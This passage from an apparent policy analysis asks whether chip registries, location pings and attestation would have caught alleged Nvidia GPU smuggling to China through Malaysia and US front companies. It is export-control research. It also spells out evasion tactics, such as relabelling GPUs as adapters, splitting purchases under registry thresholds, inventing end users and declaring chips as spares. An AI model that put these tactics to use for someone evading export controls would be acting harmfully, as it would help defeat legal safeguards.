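If every chip passed an identity inspection in December 2026, none could be in China that month, but some could have spent 2025 there and been returned before the inspection. Shipping a server costs little compared with its price, and Megaspeed has known about the American investigation since June 2025 at the latest. However, bringing back tens of thousands of GPUs would have been conspicuous and would have deprived the Chinese customers of their computing power. A complete inventory would therefore still be strong evidence against large-scale diversion, but weaker evidence against the diversion of a few hundred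 servers.

A record of monthly pings would have left much less room for doubt. If every installed chip had had to reply each month from delivery onward, one that arrived in January 2025 could have had more than 20 dated replies from Malaysia by December 2026. A customer in Shenzhen could have used that chip for only a few weeks between replies, which would hardly have justified shipping it there and back.

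The record would also help show when a server disappeared. If auditors find in December 2026 that a server delivered in January 2025 is missing, it could have left at any time in those 23 months. Malaysian investigators would need to know whether it left before or after the country's permit rule took effect on 14 July 2025. If the chip's last reply came on 1 September 2025, the server was still in Malaysia after the rule took effect.

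Chips still in boxes would have produced no such history. Most of the Blackwell chips in Bloomberg's account had arrived by about June 2025, so with a 60-day deadline for a first reply, those still in storage would have been overdue by August. The landmarks would have revealed much the same gap that Bloomberg found in December, but with a serial number for each chip. Someone would still have had to visit the warehouses to find out whether the chips were there.

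Megaspeed could start such a record now, but it could not reconstruct the missing months. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds to use its location software may not help much, because Nvidia has already stopped selling to Megaspeed and so has less leverage. The inventory may also go out of date quickly. DayOne is moving to end Speedmatrix's lease, and a count taken before then would not show where any servers there went afterward.

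### Chinese customers and Malaysian chips

Megaspeed could have served customers in China without sending them any hardware. Malaysiakini describes it as one of many Southeast Asian neoclouds that offer Chinese clients remote access to advanced Nvidia chips. An engineer in Shenzhen would upload data and a program to a server in Malaysia, run the program on the GPUs there, and download the results.

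The GPUs would pass every location check, because a chip's response time is the same whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company is using it.

Nvidia has said that export rules allowed Megaspeed's cloud services, according to Thairath Online. The remote access rule of November 2026 can require a licence for such services. A full 18 MW site could hold about 16 times the rule's threshold of roughly 95 H100 servers, so renting even a tenth of that capacity to Chinese companies would have put Speedmatrix over the threshold.

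Compliance with the rule depends on who the customers are and what type of work they do on the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, and requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. To check compliance, an auditor would need contracts, payment records and logs showing which accounts used which GPUs. The second part of Megaspeed's audit, on its export control practices, could cover these records, so it may reveal more about Chinese use than the census.

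Ownership is a separate problem, because the licence rule of November 2023 covers buyers anywhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China. Nvidia says that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and operates entirely outside China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, and the letter from Cotton's office cites reporting that most of the company's executives were based there. Such ties alone do not make a company Chinese under the rule. But if Megaspeed's real headquarters or parent was in China, unlicensed sales to it after the rule took effect would have been violations, even if auditors found every chip in Malaysia.

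## What would tracking have shown when the buyer was a US front company?

Megaspeed imported its chips into Malaysia and Indonesia under its own name. In three American cases, prosecutors say that companies acquired restricted GPUs in the United States and then sent them to China through Southeast Asia. The companies were Janford Realtor in Florida, and ALX Solutions and Earthmade Computer in California.

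A sale between two American companies needs no export licence and creates no export record. In the Houston case, Lenovo called its sale to a Texas shell company "a standard U.S. domestic sale", according to The Wire China. What a chip registry could have shown therefore depends on where it begins. A registry that began at the factory could have listed a property company as the holder of hundreds of GPUs before any of them left Florida. One that began at the border, as the Chip Security Act does, would have missed that purchase, although it could still have flagged ALX, which shipped to freight forwarders. Earthmade would have been harder to spot either way because it had a real business selling servers.

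### What prosecutors allege

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), on the Tampa case, says that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property deal. From September 2023 to November 2025, Ho, Li, Jing Chen and Brian Raymond allegedly used the company as a front. The indictment describes Raymond as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs, according to *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025). The other three allegedly found customers in China and placed orders through Janford and another American company.

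The website techyes reports that Janford paid Raymond's company nearly $2 million. OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* adds that the distributor had acquired its hardware legally. On this account, the chips were sold at least twice in the US before they left the country.

Prosecutors say two exports took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly lied about the destination, wrote fake contracts and sent the goods through Malaysia and Thailand. More than $3.89 million came from China by wire transfer to pay for the exports.

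Prosecutors in Los Angeles filed a criminal complaint against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped* says the pair's company, ALX Solutions, exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs and other technology between October 2022 and July 2025. Freifeld of Reuters reports that the GPUs included H100s. ALX opened shortly after the United States began requiring licences for such chips. It allegedly sent at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, and falsely labelled one in December 2024. Agents who searched its office found messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

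Earthmade is the largest and newest of the three cases. Police arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (Department of Justice, 2026) quotes an FBI official who said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. The indictment covers 2023 and 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). The indictment accuses Lui and others of buying restricted servers through Earthmade, sending them through Malaysia and Singapore, and submitting false documents that named permissible end users and destinations. Lui faces two conspiracy charges and one smuggling charge.

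These remain allegations. EconoTimes did not say whether any of the guilty pleas, judgments or rulings it counted in December 2026 came from the Janford or ALX case.

### A property company with 400 GPUs

If BIS had run a registry that began at the factory and required every seller to report a chip's serial number and new holder before delivery, Raymond's company would have had to report selling A100s to Janford Realtor of Tampa. An official could then have asked why a property company wanted them, even without evidence of smuggling.

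The official could also have asked where Janford would run them. An eight-GPU A100 server from Nvidia draws up to 6.5 kW, so 400 GPUs in such servers would need:

50 × 6.5 kW = 325 kW

That is too much power for an ordinary small office, but many commercial data centres could supply it. A power check would have forced Janford to name a building but done little else, whereas it would have revealed a lot about Company-1's $2.5 billion of servers.

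Checking the building would have been much easier than in Malaysia. BIS has its own agents in the United States, and they don't need a foreign government's permission to visit an address in Florida, though they may need the owner's consent or a warrant.

All this depends on sellers reporting each sale before delivery. A courier can fly a pallet from Florida to Kuala Lumpur in days. If sellers had been allowed to report up to 30 days after a sale, the registry might have listed Janford as the holder of GPUs that were already in China.

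The flag would also have been easy to avoid. Florida charges $125 to register a new limited liability company, so Ho and Li could have set up another one with a name that suggested cloud computing. Or Raymond, who prosecutors say was part of the scheme, could have left Janford out of the registry and listed the GPUs as stock of his own company, a hardware distributor with an obvious reason to hold them. The registry would have looked normal until somebody asked to see the chips or asked why they had been in stock for so long.

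So the company's odd name is a weak basis for judging registries in general. A more ordinary name would have removed that clue, but Janford would still have had nowhere to run the GPUs.

### A reseller with a reason to hold servers

Earthmade needed much less disguise. Kovar notes that its website offers a wide range of Supermicro-based servers and that it appears to resell several Nvidia products. An official who saw Earthmade in the registry would have seen purchases that were normal for a computer reseller.

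One transaction in the indictment makes it possible to estimate how many. Lui allegedly ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur:

$7.6 million / 27 ≈ $281,000

At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 GPUs if each server held eight. Running the servers would take almost 13 MW at 12 kW each. These figures assume that the 27 servers were typical and that prosecutors valued the rest the same way.

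A registry could give resellers, say, 90 days to name the next holder. If Earthmade had named nobody, its apparent stock would have grown to hundreds of servers, far more than a small reseller would want to keep. That would have been a good reason to visit its warehouse.

Lui could have avoided the build-up by entering the same false end users that he allegedly put on the export documents. Ten invented Malaysian customers with 107 servers each would have needed only about 1.3 MW per customer, which is plausible for a company renting space in a commercial data centre. The registry would have matched the export papers, as it would have in the Super Micro case, and someone in Malaysia would have had to check the declared sites to find that the entries were false.

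Kovar reports that, according to the indictment, a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer based in China. With a registry, the official could have looked up their serial numbers and declared address, then asked to see the servers there.

### Freight forwarders at the border

A registry that began tracking chips only at export could still have flagged ALX's shipments. If it had required a data centre address for every exported GPU, ALX would have had to supply one. A freight forwarder's warehouse would have looked suspicious from the first shipment, because forwarders arrange transport for other companies and do not normally run AI servers.

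Exporters already have to give similar information in the ordinary export declaration. They must list the final recipient separately from any intermediate one, so naming a forwarder as the final recipient leaves the real customer unidentified. But US rules allow exporters to file as little as two hours before an air shipment departs. BIS could have stopped the first shipment only if a computer had checked the declaration against a list of known forwarders and held the goods automatically. If an analyst had noticed the pattern after several shipments, BIS would still have had time to stop later ones, because ALX allegedly kept shipping for almost three years.

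A registry that starts at the border would miss GPUs that an exporter declares as ordinary computer parts, because nobody would know to register them. If registration had started at the factory, the registry would still have listed the missing GPUs as belonging to ALX at an address in California. An agent who visited that address and did not find them would have had reason to investigate, however ALX had labelled the boxes.

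The payments were also a clue, but none of the three designs would have recorded them. The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* notes that ALX officially shipped to Southeast Asia while companies in China and Hong Kong paid. The Department of Justice says the listed recipients paid ALX nothing, but one company in China sent $1 million in January 2024. Two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Their location matched the paperwork, but shipping companies seldom buy AI servers on that scale. A registry could also record who paid for the chips, as reported by the exporter. A smuggler could lie about the payer, but bank records would then contradict the entry.

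Under the November 2026 licence rule, ALX would have had to apply for a licence before shipping to its forwarders. Janford might have claimed the exemption for American companies by saying it was equipping its own site in Malaysia. But BIS would then have received a report that a Tampa property company was sending GPUs abroad, the record missing from the original case.

### The gap in the Chip Security Act

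The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted by Rehman, covers chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". It doesn't cover a sale from Alabama to Florida, because an in-country transfer must be within a foreign country. The June amendment covers the same three kinds of transaction and exempts chips inside the United States.

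Janford's A100s eventually left the United States, and a shipment out of the country is an export even if the shipper is a smuggler. The requirement would therefore have applied to them on paper, but the smuggler would have been responsible for complying with it. Whether the chips carried any tracking mechanism would have depended on which mechanism Commerce had chosen and whether the manufacturer had also put it in chips for American customers.

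| Mechanism | What a chip sold at home and secretly exported would carry |
|---|---|
| Ping function that the manufacturer builds into every chip | The function, but no entry on a list of exported chips that should reply |
| Ping software that the foreign operator installs | Nothing |
| Audits at the foreign buyer's approved site | Nothing, and no approved site to audit |
| Periodic statements from a trusted company | Nothing |

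Nvidia might build a ping function into all its chips, since it cannot know when it makes them which ones will be resold abroad. That would be a useful side effect of the act, but the act would not require it. The function would also achieve little without a list of domestic chips, because nobody would notice when one of them failed to reply.

The gap is narrower when an exporter lies about the customer but not the goods, as Lui allegedly did. The export to Malaysia would then trigger the act, and Commerce could require replies from the address on the paperwork or send an auditor there. Smugglers who hide the chips altogether would benefit most from the gap.

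The act's optional record would not close this gap, because it would also cover only exported chips. The stronger mechanisms that Commerce could require later would apply only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip abroad. Rehman estimates that they might not arrive until about four years after the act passes.

Congress could instead require a registry entry at the first sale and every resale, including sales inside the United States. This would come close to CSET's recommendation that one body know where every chip is supposed to be. American universities and cloud companies would object to the extra paperwork, and BIS might need new legal powers because its existing ones mainly concern exports. But the burden could be small if sellers did most of the reporting. A large cloud company that buys 50,000 GPUs and keeps them would appear once, in the seller's report, while a reseller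 would have to report each sale.

### Could an A100 have answered a location check?

Distance would have been easier to establish in Florida than in Malaysia. Every part of mainland China is more than 10,000 km from Tampa. A signed reply reaching a Tampa landmark server in under 66 ms would therefore prove that the chip was not there:

2 × 10,000 km / 300 km per ms ≈ 67 ms

The equivalent limit for a landmark in Singapore is 13 ms. Ordinary internet connections within Florida can meet the 66 ms limit even with considerable congestion.

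The problem with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, is signing the reply. The attestation that verifiers used in the H100 demonstration is part of confidential computing, a feature that protects data while a GPU is processing it. Nvidia introduced that feature with the H100, so a tracking system should not rely on an A100 to produce the same proof.

If the GPUs didn't sign their replies, Janford could have left a cheap laptop in Tampa to reply for all 400 of them. A verifier could have made this harder by sending a calculation that only a powerful GPU could finish quickly. A quick, correct answer would show that such a GPU was probably nearby, but not that it was the one on the list. Unless the verifier tested all 400 at once, Janford could have kept a few A100s in Florida to answer for the rest.

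An inspection would have been more useful. Nvidia's management software displays a serial number that matches the one printed on the board. An inspector could have started the server from a clean drive, with software Janford could not have altered, and compared that number with the registry. This is weaker than attestation because a skilled forger might change the number stored on the board, but that is still much harder than faking a sticker. A visit would also have been decisive if the declared site had contained no GPUs.

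A registry would have worked equally well for old and new chips if it had begun early enough. Nvidia had been selling the A100 for about four years when the first of these shipments left. A registry that began with new chips in 2024 would have had no record of an A100 bought in 2021, unless it also required owners to register older chips before reselling them.

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, cited the Tampa case as a reason to require location verification, according to The Edge Singapore. The case supports the proposal only in part, because the only chips that prosecutors say reached China were the A100s, which were the least able to take part in a secure ping check. The H100s and H200s could have signed replies to a ping, but law enforcement stopped them before they reached China.

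The A100s were older chips, but they were a substantial part of the alleged scheme. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, just above the main control threshold, so 400 of them provide about 2 million. If each of the ten supercomputers held eight H100s, the shipments that law enforcement stopped contained 130 newer GPUs, also with about 2 million TPP in total. By this measure, about half of the computing power got through, and a tracking law that covered only chips capable of attestation would have missed the A100s that provided it.

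The wording of the Chip Security Act allows for older chips. It requires techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, so Commerce could choose audits for the A100 and pings for newer models.

### Small lots and large ones

The cases differ greatly in scale. The table uses Earthmade's price of $281,000 per server and assumes that ALX's "tens of millions" were $30 million, all for eight-GPU servers.

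| | Janford, completed exports | ALX Solutions | Earthmade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total GPUs | 400 A100s | About 850 | About 8,500 |
| Shipments | 2 | At least 21 | Not public |
| Typical shipment | 200 GPUs | 5 servers | 27 servers in one known order |
| Power to run everything | About 0.3 MW | About 1.3 MW | About 13 MW |

A registry might investigate only buyers that acquire at least 100 GPUs, to limit paperwork. Smugglers could then buy 99 through each front company. They would need five companies for Janford's 400 A100s and 86 for Earthmade's 8,500 GPUs. Finding five people willing to sign false papers is realistic, but finding 86 would be much harder, and any of them could talk to the police.

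Small shipments can also consist of loose GPUs. The Department of Justice describes the 50 H200s as separate from the supercomputers, so they would have had no server serial number to trace. A registry that recorded only servers could have lost track of them once someone removed them from a machine.

Earthmade's alleged exports went on long enough for even a late warning to be useful. Suppose the $176 million that Earthmade received between January and October 2024 paid for about 62 servers every month, and each server had to send its first signed reply from Malaysia within 60 days. About 125 servers would have left before the first reply was overdue. If BIS had then stopped Earthmade's exports, it could have kept the other 500 from shipping. This assumes that the GPUs could sign replies and that Earthmade described them honestly on export.

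The same rule could have stopped most of ALX's alleged shipments. If its 21 shipments were evenly spaced between October 2022 and December 2024, one left every five or six weeks. With a 60-day deadline, the first reply would have been overdue before the third shipment left, so up to 19 shipments could still have been stopped. Janford completed only two exports, within about four months. Even if its GPUs had been able to reply, the deadline would have come too late to stop the first 200 or so, and perhaps all 400.

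Some Chinese buyers want very few chips. C4ADS found that universities and research institutions in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts that went through companies without the relevant credentials. Seven eight-GPU servers could have supplied all 56, and a front company could buy that many without reaching a 100-GPU threshold. Earthmade's alleged exports would have contained about 150 times as many GPUs, so a registry with a threshold could miss many small deals and still expose the schemes that move the most computing power.

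## Would tracking have caught chips relabelled in a US warehouse?

Earthmade's owner allegedly lied about who would receive his servers, but his papers still described them as servers. In the Houston case, which investigators call Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors say smugglers also disguised the chips. Workers in New Jersey covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and the export filings called the goods adapters.

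New labels can fool a customs officer who reads only the box, and they would also fool officers who looked chips up in a registry by barcode. Relabelling doesn't change the secret key inside a chip, but nobody at the US border reads that key today, and reading it would take more than a handheld scanner. A registry of domestic sales would have been more likely to catch the relabelled chips, because it could have prompted an official to visit a vacant office in Texas before the first chips left the country.

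### What Hsu admitted and what Gong and Yuan deny

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

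Prosecutors charged two other men separately. Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, was charged with conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States. Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, was charged with conspiring to violate export controls. In March 2026 The Wire China reported that both had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston. It did not report a sentence for Hsu, whose hearing had been due on 18 February. There may have been developments in any of the three cases since then.

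Most of the detail comes from BIS special agents' affidavits in two criminal complaints, which need only show probable cause. O'Neill (2025) describes the evidence against Gong, and Fox (2025) describes the evidence against Yuan.

### Three different sums of $50 million

Hsu agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). That is about $22,900 per GPU. Accounts of the case also give three separate figures of about $50 million, for the money Hsu received from China, the chips that reached China, and what the government seized.

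The Department of Justice's release is inconsistent about the seizures. Its subtitle gives the total as more than $50 million in GPUs, but its first paragraph refers to "Nvidia technologies and cash". The release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, mentions only GPUs.

The seizures described in detail add up to about $38 million, not $50 million. Agents valued the hardware from a New Jersey warehouse at $30.3 million and a later batch of A100s at $663,000. They also stopped 32 boards in Atlanta, worth about $5.9 million at the average price in that order, and received $1 million from people trying to get the New Jersey hardware back. The remaining amount, at least $12 million, must be cash or goods that the affidavits do not list, so it is safer to describe the $50 million as including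 cash.

Click2Houston also reports that law enforcement prevented about $100 million in further exports. Hsu had paid only $53 million of the $160.8 million, according to Covering Katy News, so much of that $100 million may have been hardware the seller never delivered.

### From Lenovo to "adapters"

Hsu bought from Lenovo, which says he deceived it. Most of the goods were baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs. A baseboard contains the valuable part of an AI server but has no ordinary processor, power supply or case.

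The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards totalling $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The second was for 300 baseboards totalling $55.6 million, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. The Wire China identifies the buyer as Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, which had sent Hsu $1.5 million for the deposit. BIS agents stopped the first part of the second order in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, and CyberScoop reports that its shipping information was "incorrect and misclassified". Covering Katy News says the shipment held 32 chips, but The Wire China's figure of 32 baseboards, or up to 256 GPUs, fits the order better.

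After that, Hsu began sending goods through warehouses around New York. O'Neill says that a logistics company there received orders giving only the number, weight and size of the pallets, not their contents. Gong allegedly hired workers, whom the group called engineers, to "test and inspect" the goods, but they actually changed the labels. A member of their group chat specified two stickers for each GPU, one to cover the barcode and one to cover Nvidia's trademark. On 29 April 2025 the workers finished 60 units, apparently baseboards. The boxes received new serial numbers, product numbers and QR codes, and the description "Adapter Group".

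| Date | Hardware | Description on papers or labels | Stated destination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 60 H100 baseboards | Computer servers | United States, according to Hsu's statement to Lenovo | Reached Hong Kong through Singapore |
| February 2025 | 32 baseboards | Misclassified | Thailand, according to Hsu's statement to Lenovo | BIS stopped them in Atlanta |
| March to May 2025 | Relabelled goods, quantity not public | Adapter group, module or board | Mostly an air freight facility near Toronto's airport | Agents believe that at least one shipment reached Hong Kong |
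| May 2025 | Baseboards, servers and GPUs worth $30.3 million | Adapter group | Not public | BIS removed them from the New Jersey warehouse |
| June 2025 | 85 A100s | Contactors controller | Germany, then Taiwan | BIS stopped them before their flight |

Agents learned of the New Jersey pallets on 10 May 2025. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two workers cover Nvidia's labels, and one of them told him this was for "export purposes". BIS removed the goods on 13 May. The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen them and offered him $1 million for their return. Yuan allegedly arranged for six people to check the hardware before the payment. BIS formally detained it on 28 May, when three trucks arrived to collect it.

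The 85 A100s passed through the Virginia office of Yuan's company. An employee who was helping the investigators removed the Nvidia labels on request and gave them to the agents. According to the employee, Yuan did not want fake labels added because they would look suspicious. But the GPUs had fake labels by the time agents found the pallet in another New Jersey warehouse.

### What the labels hid

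If a customs officer had scanned a SANDKYAN barcode and searched for it in a registry of controlled chips, the officer would have found nothing, just as with a real adapter, and would have had no reason to hold the box.

Opening it would have been more useful. The agents recognised the baseboards by sight and in photographs, although somebody had to know what to look for. Even so, BIS could not determine the model of 23 baseboards because their labels had been altered. These were probably A100s, because a list that the smugglers' own inspectors carried includes 43 A100 modules, which matches the 20 A100 baseboards that BIS identified plus the 23 it couldn't.

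The labels also hid where the hardware had come from. Among the newly delivered pallets, agents found only one invoice and two bills of lading. The invoice was for 100 H200s that a US supplier had sold to an Australian company, with Australia as the final destination. The bills of lading named a retailer in Massachusetts. Agents had to reconstruct the rest of the purchases from other records and witnesses.

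Attestation could have shortened that work. BIS detained 91 H200 baseboards, which hold 728 GPUs:

91 × 8 = 728

Each of these GPUs could have proved its identity even after it was relabelled. If a registry had linked their keys to sales, agents would have known the last declared holder of each one. For the A100s, as in the Tampa case, agents would have had to rely on the serial numbers stored on the boards.

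### What a border check would require

To test a baseboard, an officer would need a compatible host machine, a power supply and cooling. The 85 loose A100s would also have needed a baseboard. The eight GPUs on an H200 baseboard can together draw 5.6 kW at full load, though signing a message takes far less. Customs would therefore need test benches at the main cargo airports and staff who could handle boards worth nearly $200,000 each without damaging them. The test would not need an internet connection, because a laptop could send the random number and check the signature against a stored copy of the manufacturer's certificates.

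Customs would also need access to a registry that covered domestic sales, because a registry that began at export would have had no entry for these "adapters". Even a match would not prove smuggling, since companies lawfully export used GPUs and send others abroad for repair. According to *DOJ*, Axios' report on the arrests, Nvidia told Reuters that millions of controlled GPUs were in service.

The number of shipments is a bigger obstacle than the equipment. The United States exports roughly $2 trillion of goods a year. If the average shipment is worth $100,000, which is only an assumption, that makes 20 million shipments, or about 55,000 a day. Checking only those that exporters declare as GPUs would be manageable, but it would have missed every adapter in this case. Suppose instead that customs tested everything described as electronic or electrical equipment, and that this was a tenth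 of the total. If each test took two officers an hour, the work would need about 2,200 full-time officers:

2,000,000 × 2 hours / 1,800 hours a year ≈ 2,200

Testing one in a hundred of those shipments would take only about 22 officers, but it would rarely catch anyone. The Wire China reports that investigators uncovered five shipments that passed through the relabelling warehouses. With a random one per cent sample, the chance of testing at least one of the five would have been about 5 per cent:

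1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05

If customs had instead chosen shipments by their paperwork, and that had given each of the five a one-in-three chance of being tested, the chance of testing at least one would have been 87 per cent.

The filings did contain clues. From 12 March to at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company declared that it was shipping adapters, which it said needed no licence, to an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. Like ALX's freight forwarders, the facility was unlikely to be the real user. The shipping company left the export classification number blank, which O'Neill calls a tactic for hiding what a shipment is, though an honest exporter of ordinary adapters might also leave it blank. The filings named a Colorado company as the exporter, but agents who visited its address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

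A computer could have searched for that combination without any information from the chips. If the search had then led an officer to open a box, finding eight GPUs labelled "adapter" would have been reason enough to hold the shipment. Attestation would have been most useful after that, to identify the GPUs and find out who had bought them.

Smugglers can adapt to this kind of screening too, by naming a real Canadian electronics company as the recipient or by avoiding the export filing. The US generally requires no filing for goods that will stay in Canada unless they need a licence, so smugglers who falsely claim that Canada is the final destination can leave customs with no electronic record to screen.

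### Why the location check would have stayed silent

The baseboards had no power in the warehouses, so they could not have replied to a landmark server. The first order also did not need to go through Texas. A courier collected it from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took it to New York and flew it to Singapore.

A missing reply could still have raised a flag if the rules had covered domestic sales, but the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not cover them. Hsu inspected the first 60 baseboards in North Carolina on 12 November 2024, and they left for Singapore on 25 November. If Hao Global took delivery between those dates and each GPU had to reply within 60 days, all 480 GPUs would have been overdue by 24 January 2025. By then they would already have been in China, or at least Hong Kong, for weeks. But the flag would have come a month before agents stopped the second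 order in Atlanta, and before any of it had left Lenovo.

It is less clear whether a flag would have stopped Lenovo's sales. On 14 March, 18 days after the Atlanta stop, Hao Global arranged to collect more GPUs from the same seller. The affidavits do not show whether nobody had warned Lenovo, a warning had not worked, or investigators wanted to see where the next shipment would go. A warning about overdue replies would have been weaker than the evidence from Atlanta, where agents had the hardware in front of them.

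The same deadline would have been far too long for the New Jersey goods. According to a document that Yuan's colleagues later circulated, the buyers took delivery between 30 April and 9 May. The first replies would have been due on 29 June, almost seven weeks after BIS removed the hardware. Even a two-week deadline would have expired on 14 May, a day after the removal.

### A vacant office and a story about spare parts

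A registry that required Lenovo to report its sales before delivery would have shown the first order going to Hao Global, a company that had been dormant since 2014. Prosecutors described the company as a shell with virtually no assets, according to KEDT (2025), and its business address was a vacant office suite in Sugar Land, near Houston. At 10 kW each, the servers built around 60 H100 baseboards would have needed about 600 kW, more than any ordinary office suite can supply.

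Hsu placed the order in October and the baseboards left the country on 25 November, so an official would have had more than three weeks to visit the address or ask Hsu where the servers would run. He could have named a commercial data centre instead, but BIS could have checked with its owner. This is the earliest point at which any of the three designs could have exposed the scheme. Relabelling the GPUs as adapters would not have helped Hsu at that stage, because BIS would have been asking him to produce particular GPUs.

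An identity inspection would have worked for the same reason if it had started from the registry's list of Hao Global's chips. Inspectors who went to Sugar Land would have found none of those chips. They would have had no reason to visit the New Jersey warehouse, because nobody had declared it as a site for AI servers.

A dated registry would also have made it harder to invent a buyer afterwards. In June 2025, according to Fox, Yuan's colleagues discussed presenting his Virginia company as the customer for the detained goods. One planning document described a Colorado company in the supposed chain of sales as a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny, and suggested building it a website. It also listed contracts and invoices that still had to be filled in. Yuan allegedly warned that some of the dates were wrong and that the manipulation would be obvious. If every sale had needed a registry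 entry before delivery, BIS could have checked who held the chips in early May, and any new owner added in June would have had a June date on the entry.

Part of the cover story would have been a problem for location checks, though. The group planned to say that some of the hardware was for use in the United States as "stock for maintenance services". Data centres do keep spare GPUs, and a spare may sit in its box for a year without replying to a landmark. If a ping rule exempted spares, smugglers could declare their chips as spares. BIS could limit the exemption to a small share of the GPUs a company already has running, which would have left Hao Global with no exemption.

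## When did checks on the buyer work, and when did insiders defeat them?

Lenovo believed Hsu's account of who would use its GPUs. Eight months before his first order, another American seller had doubted a similar story, and the people who told it received nothing from that seller. In Taiwan, prosecutors say that an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees helped a buyer pass the same kind of check, and that 74 servers then went to China.

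Tracking would have added nothing in the first case, because no chip left the seller. In the Taiwanese case, a chip registry that relied on the sellers' reports would have recorded the false site that their own staff had approved. Those employees would have found it harder to forge the chips' signatures, and testing three servers would probably have exposed the scheme.

### The order the seller refused

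In March 2026 prosecutors in Georgia charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle goods and violate export controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* says that from May 2023 they tried to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and send them to China. None of the three had admitted anything when prosecutors announced the charges. CRN quotes a message in which English asked for written assurance that the plan was legal, so he may argue that he did not know it was illegal.

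According to the complaints, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, and 600 of them contained controlled chips. He certified in writing that the servers were not destined for China. In January 2024 he paid the seller more than $20 million.

CRN gives a smaller figure, 232 servers for $61,788,560, from a purchase order dated 29 December 2023. This order may have been a first instalment. At the same price of $266,330 a server, 600 servers would cost about $160 million. The remaining $10 million would be a plausible price for 150 servers without controlled chips.

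The sale fell through after an email in which English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to a discussion of an upcoming compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied in. In early February the chipmaker, probably Nvidia, tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. The seller put the order on hold and returned the money.

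English tried again in April, in the name of a second Thai company and with another signed certificate, but that deal failed too. The U.S. Department of Justice says he wanted 500 servers, while CRN says 500 GPUs, which would not fill a whole number of eight-GPU servers.

### How much the refusal proves

Nvidia told CRN that the complaint showed "our due diligence process works well". That seems fair for these two orders. English's email was a blunder, and a more careful buyer would have had somebody in Bangkok answer the seller's questions. But Nvidia's attempt to find the end user was a separate check, and it failed for a different reason. The seller looks careless for accepting a large payment before the review was complete, but it had not shipped anything.

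The result is weak evidence of how often such checks succeed. Nvidia said that the three did not receive GPUs "from us", so they may have found some elsewhere. In March 2024, a month after the failed verification, Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that mentioned customers in China and profits of millions of dollars per order. He may have been exaggerating to attract partners.

The seller was also probably Super Micro, which in 2024 was selling servers to Company-1, allegedly with the help of two insiders, Liaw and Chang. If both accounts are right, Super Micro's checks stopped a customer that had no help from insiders but missed Company-1, which did.

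None of the three tracking designs applies to an order that the seller refuses, because there is no chip to register, ping or inspect. A list of refused buyers would have been more useful, because a buyer whom one seller turns away can try a reseller that asks fewer questions. English went back to the same seller within about two months, using a different Thai company, so the list would have needed to name him as well as the companies. Since November 2026, a sale to Thailand has needed a licence, which gives BIS a chance to notice when the same person is behind two applications.

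If the seller had believed him, tracking would have mattered. Suppose the 232 servers had reached Thailand on 1 February 2024 and each chip had 60 days to send its first signed reply. If the servers had gone straight on to China, all 232 would have been overdue on 1 April, just as English was preparing to order 500 more. The flag would have come too late to stop the first batch, but in time to stop the second if the registry had recorded who placed each order.

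### How the Taiwanese buyer passed

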